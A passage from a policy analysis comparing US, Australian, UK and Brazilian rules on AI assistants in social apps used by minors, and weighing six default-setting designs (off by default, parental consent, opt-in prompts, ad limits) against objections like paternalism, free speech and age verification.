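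On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways. He argued that its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using these products. A rule requiring assistants to be off by default would avoid that objection, because a teenager could still turn one on.

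Several federal bills take different approaches, and none appears to have become law. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. As introduced, the ban would cover an assistant only if the company designed it to encourage something like friendship, but the age checks would apply to general chatbots too. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* mentions that a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 to advance a bill restricting children's use of chatbots. This was probably the GUARD Act, which went to the 22-member Judiciary Committee.

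The CHATBOT Act, introduced on 28 April 2026, would require parental controls. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), published in June, combines parental settings with safety by design, independent audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children.

Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act is aimed more at the operator's income. According to congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), the bill would ban targeted ads and profiling where a company knows that a chatbot's user is under 18, and would let parents sue. The bill's findings, in the US Senate's *119 S 4199*, include the concerns that companies can put ads into a chatbot's replies, where minors would struggle to recognise them, and that chatbots often look like direct messages, as My AI does, which can confuse minors. But the bill's main provisions would leave the assistant in the chat list.

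Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to its technology commission, JCOTS, for study in 2026. The commission's *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends regulating design features, not content, and setting defaults that respect privacy while leaving users a choice.

### Australia, the United Kingdom and Brazil

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main social platforms, including Snapchat, Instagram and X, to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A 14-year-old who obeys the rule has no access to Snapchat's My AI but can still find Meta AI in WhatsApp and Messenger, which the law does not cover. Separate industry codes, in force since March 2026, require chatbot companies to keep sexual material and content encouraging self-harm away from minors. These codes restrict what an assistant may generate but do not regulate its placement in the app.

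In June 2026 the UK government announced that it would bar under-16s from social media and ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) argues that romance is the wrong target, because teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant. The same criticism applies to built-in assistants, since a lonely 16-year-old could confide in one that never flirts. The ICO's code for services that children use already expects high-privacy settings by default, but this affects what an operator does with the chats and doesn't determine whether the assistant is present.

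Under Brazil's law on children online, in force since March 2026, services that minors are likely to use must default to the most protective privacy settings. The law's rules on parental supervision include regular reviews of AI tools and the option to disable nonessential functions. A messaging app works without a chatbot, so regulators could use this provision to demand an off switch, but it does not clearly require operators to turn the assistant off by default.

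| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach a general assistant in a social app? | Does it turn the assistant off by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on minors | Benchmark for a binding duty | Yes, but probably not in private messaging | Yes |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Yes, in social networks, video platforms and games | Yes |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Through general rules on manipulative design | No |
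| California's SB 243 | In force | Only if it counts as a companion | No |
| GUARD Act | Federal bill | Age checks would, and the ban might | No |
| CHATBOT Act, SAFE KIDS Act | Federal bills | Probably | No, they rely mainly on parental settings |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Federal bill | Yes, if the company knows the user is a minor | No |
| Australian codes | In force | For harmful content | No |
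| UK ban on "romantic companions" | Government plan | No | No |
| Brazil's law on children online | In force | Probably | Unclear |

### Six designs a regulator can choose

The effect of a rule depends on its details, and a company that loses money from a protective default will look for ways around it. The Commission cites the legal scholar Lauren Willis's *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014) as evidence that people seldom change their settings, but Willis mainly warns that companies can persuade people to abandon a protective default. When US regulators required banks to get customers to opt in before charging them certain overdraft fees, banks marketed the service hard, and many of the customers who overdrew most often signed up.

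In the invented figures from earlier, 600 of 1,000 teenagers use the assistant if it is on by default, and 200 use it if they have to turn it on. Of the 400 who use it only because of the default, 150 find it useful, 210 find it a minor nuisance and 40 come to rely on it in a way that harms them.

#### Off until the user turns it on

This design removes all 400 users who would use the assistant only because it is on by default. That prevents 40 cases of harmful reliance but also deprives 150 teenagers of a tool they would have liked. It does not protect anyone who would choose the assistant and then rely on it, or a teenager whose photograph someone else edits with Grok.

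An operator could comply with an off-by-default rule but defeat its purpose by keeping the icon on the main screen and treating the first tap as consent. It could also tie the assistant to something teenagers want, such as a better search function. A good rule would therefore hide the icon and search suggestions when the assistant is off, and require a separate switch in the settings to turn it on.

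#### Off until a parent consents

Teenagers could not change this default on their own, and the evidence on Teen Accounts suggests such defaults last. But perhaps few families would complete the steps to change it. If only one in ten did, 20 of the 200 teenagers who wanted the assistant would get it. Teenagers with absent or hostile parents would lose the most, including those who want to ask about abuse at home.

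The operator could bury the permission in a list that parents approve all at once when they set up an account, or prompt the teenager to keep asking. Many parents might then consent with little idea of what they had agreed to. Parental consent makes more sense for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old, and the Commission's guidelines call for giving minors more control as they grow up.

#### Removable in one step

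The assistant stays on by default, but users can remove it immediately, and those who like it lose nothing. This option would satisfy the people who complained to the BBC about WhatsApp's blue circle, but it would probably change little for the 400, since most people don't change default settings. The 40 who come to rely on the assistant would be among the least likely to remove it.

Removal can also be incomplete or temporary. An operator might hide the icon but leave the assistant in the search bar, restore the assistant with the next update, or keep the old conversations. The rule would have to cover every place the assistant appears and let users delete their chats at the same time.

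#### An active choice that includes no assistant

Under this design, users must choose an assistant or none before going on, so nobody ends up with one by doing nothing. The number of assistant users would probably be between 200 and 600, depending heavily on the wording. An operator could make "Continue with AI" a bright button and the refusal a line of grey text, or show the screen when a teenager is trying to open a friend's message. Someone who refuses might get the same screen again the next week.

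The regulator would have to require the choice and also set its wording, the order of the options and how often it appears. A screen that also listed rival assistants would please competition authorities but might suggest to a 13-year-old that everyone is supposed to pick one. Users who benefit from the assistant would lose only a few seconds, though many would have to choose before they knew what it was useful for.

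#### No prompts to switch it on

This rule protects an off-by-default setting against repeated invitations to turn the assistant on. If 800 teenagers each see one invitation a week, and those who haven't yet accepted do so at a constant rate of 2% per invitation, about 520 will have accepted within a year (800 × (1 − 0.98⁵²)).

Operators could still promote the assistant through others, by paying influencers or by letting friends bring it into group chats, where other members would see its answers. Some teenagers would also never discover an assistant they would have liked. A single neutral description in the settings or at sign-up would make this less likely without letting operators persuade teenagers to use it.

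#### Chats not used for advertising

This design does not change the number of users at first, but it gives the operator less reason to turn the assistant on by default for teenagers. EU law already bans ads based on profiling minors, and under the Commission's guidelines, chatbots should not steer minors towards purchases either.

An operator could obey a ban on targeted ads and still use teenagers' chats to choose the videos it recommends to them. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover recommendations as well, and possibly AI training. Teenagers who benefit from the assistant would lose almost nothing, unless the operator responded by limiting free use.

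The EU guidelines combine several of these designs: assistants should be off by default and easy to turn off, and apps should not encourage minors to use them or steer minors for commercial purposes. Under the guidelines, operators should also track whether their protections work. For an assistant, the most useful figure would be the share of minors who turned it on, broken down by how they did so. If 20% did so through the settings menu and 60% through a button in the search bar, that would suggest that the default had little practical effect.

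### Objections and replies

#### Paternalism

An off default leaves the decision to use a chatbot with the teenager, unlike a ban or a requirement for parental consent. A 17-year-old who can work and drive may still reasonably resent a regulator deciding that the chatbot should be hidden. The usual reply is that somebody has to set the default, and operators now set it with their own income in mind.

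An off default is effective against unwanted use because people tend to leave settings alone, but for the same reason it keeps some teenagers from a tool they would value. The 150 in the example would be free to turn the assistant on, yet they would not do it. Requiring teenagers to choose on or off respects their judgement better, provided that the operator does not design the screen where they choose.

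#### The right to information

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children's access to information, and the Commission tells platforms to weigh that right before restricting anything. Some teenagers ask chatbots about health or sex because they cannot ask anyone at home.

If an assistant is off by default, teenagers can still find information with a search engine or by opening ChatGPT without an account. But an off default would probably disadvantage lower-income teenagers more, because they are less likely to use ChatGPT. This is a reason to keep the switch simple and not require parental consent for older teenagers. It is a weaker reason to turn on by default an assistant that Common Sense Media found to fail on self-harm, since bad answers do not serve a right to information.

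#### Free speech in US courts

US courts have blocked several state laws on minors and social media under the First Amendment, including Utah's 2024 law on age checks. Companies could argue that a chatbot's answers are speech and that minors have a right to receive them, but the law on this is unsettled. In a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

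In September 2025 a federal appeals court reviewed California's SB 976, a law on teenagers' feeds, and treated two of its defaults differently. It let the state require minors' accounts to be private by default, but blocked a rule hiding the number of likes by default because it considered that rule a regulation of content. A rule that turns off every built-in assistant, regardless of content, looks more like the rule on private accounts. A ban on "romantic" chatbots may be harder to defend, even though it covers fewer products, because it depends on what the chatbot says. Virginia's commission had the same distinction in mind when it recommended regulating design.

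#### Age checks for everyone

To treat minors differently, an operator has to know which users are minors, and adults may have to prove their age too. The Commission does not accept a date of birth that users enter themselves as adequate. It also warns that less accurate methods of estimating age may process more personal data and wrongly shut some children out.

How much age checking a default rule requires depends on its design. If teenagers can switch on the assistant themselves, they don't need to pose as adults to get it, so an operator can rely on the age information it already has, though some minors with false birthdays will still get the adult setting. Strong age checks become necessary only where the law bars minors from using the assistant, as the GUARD Act would for AI companions, or requires a parent's consent.

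An operator could avoid age checks by making the assistant opt-in for everyone, and the Commission encourages platforms to extend its protections to all users. Adults would lose some benefit, since in the invented example they gained from the preset as a group. They can also find a switch more easily than a 13-year-old can.

#### A shift to less guarded chatbots

Teenagers who lose a built-in assistant might move to one with fewer safeguards. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) found that separate chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI were in a legal grey zone in both the EU and the UK. Regulating only the assistants inside social apps at that time would have pushed teenagers towards the products with the fewest rules.

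The gap has since narrowed. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, although Article 28 and its guidelines apply to platforms, not search engines. The KIDS Act would put the same duties on separate and built-in chatbots.

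An off default alone would probably push few teenagers to other apps. The 400 who use the assistant only because it is on by default would not turn on a switch to get it, so most are unlikely to install another app. The 200 who want the assistant can turn it on. A parental consent requirement is more likely to drive teenagers elsewhere, because it blocks those who have already decided they want a chatbot.

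Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT as less risky for teenagers than Meta AI in 2025. But a teenager who switches from Meta AI to another company's chatbot loses the alerts about self-harm that Meta sends to supervising parents, and the new company may not offer an equivalent.
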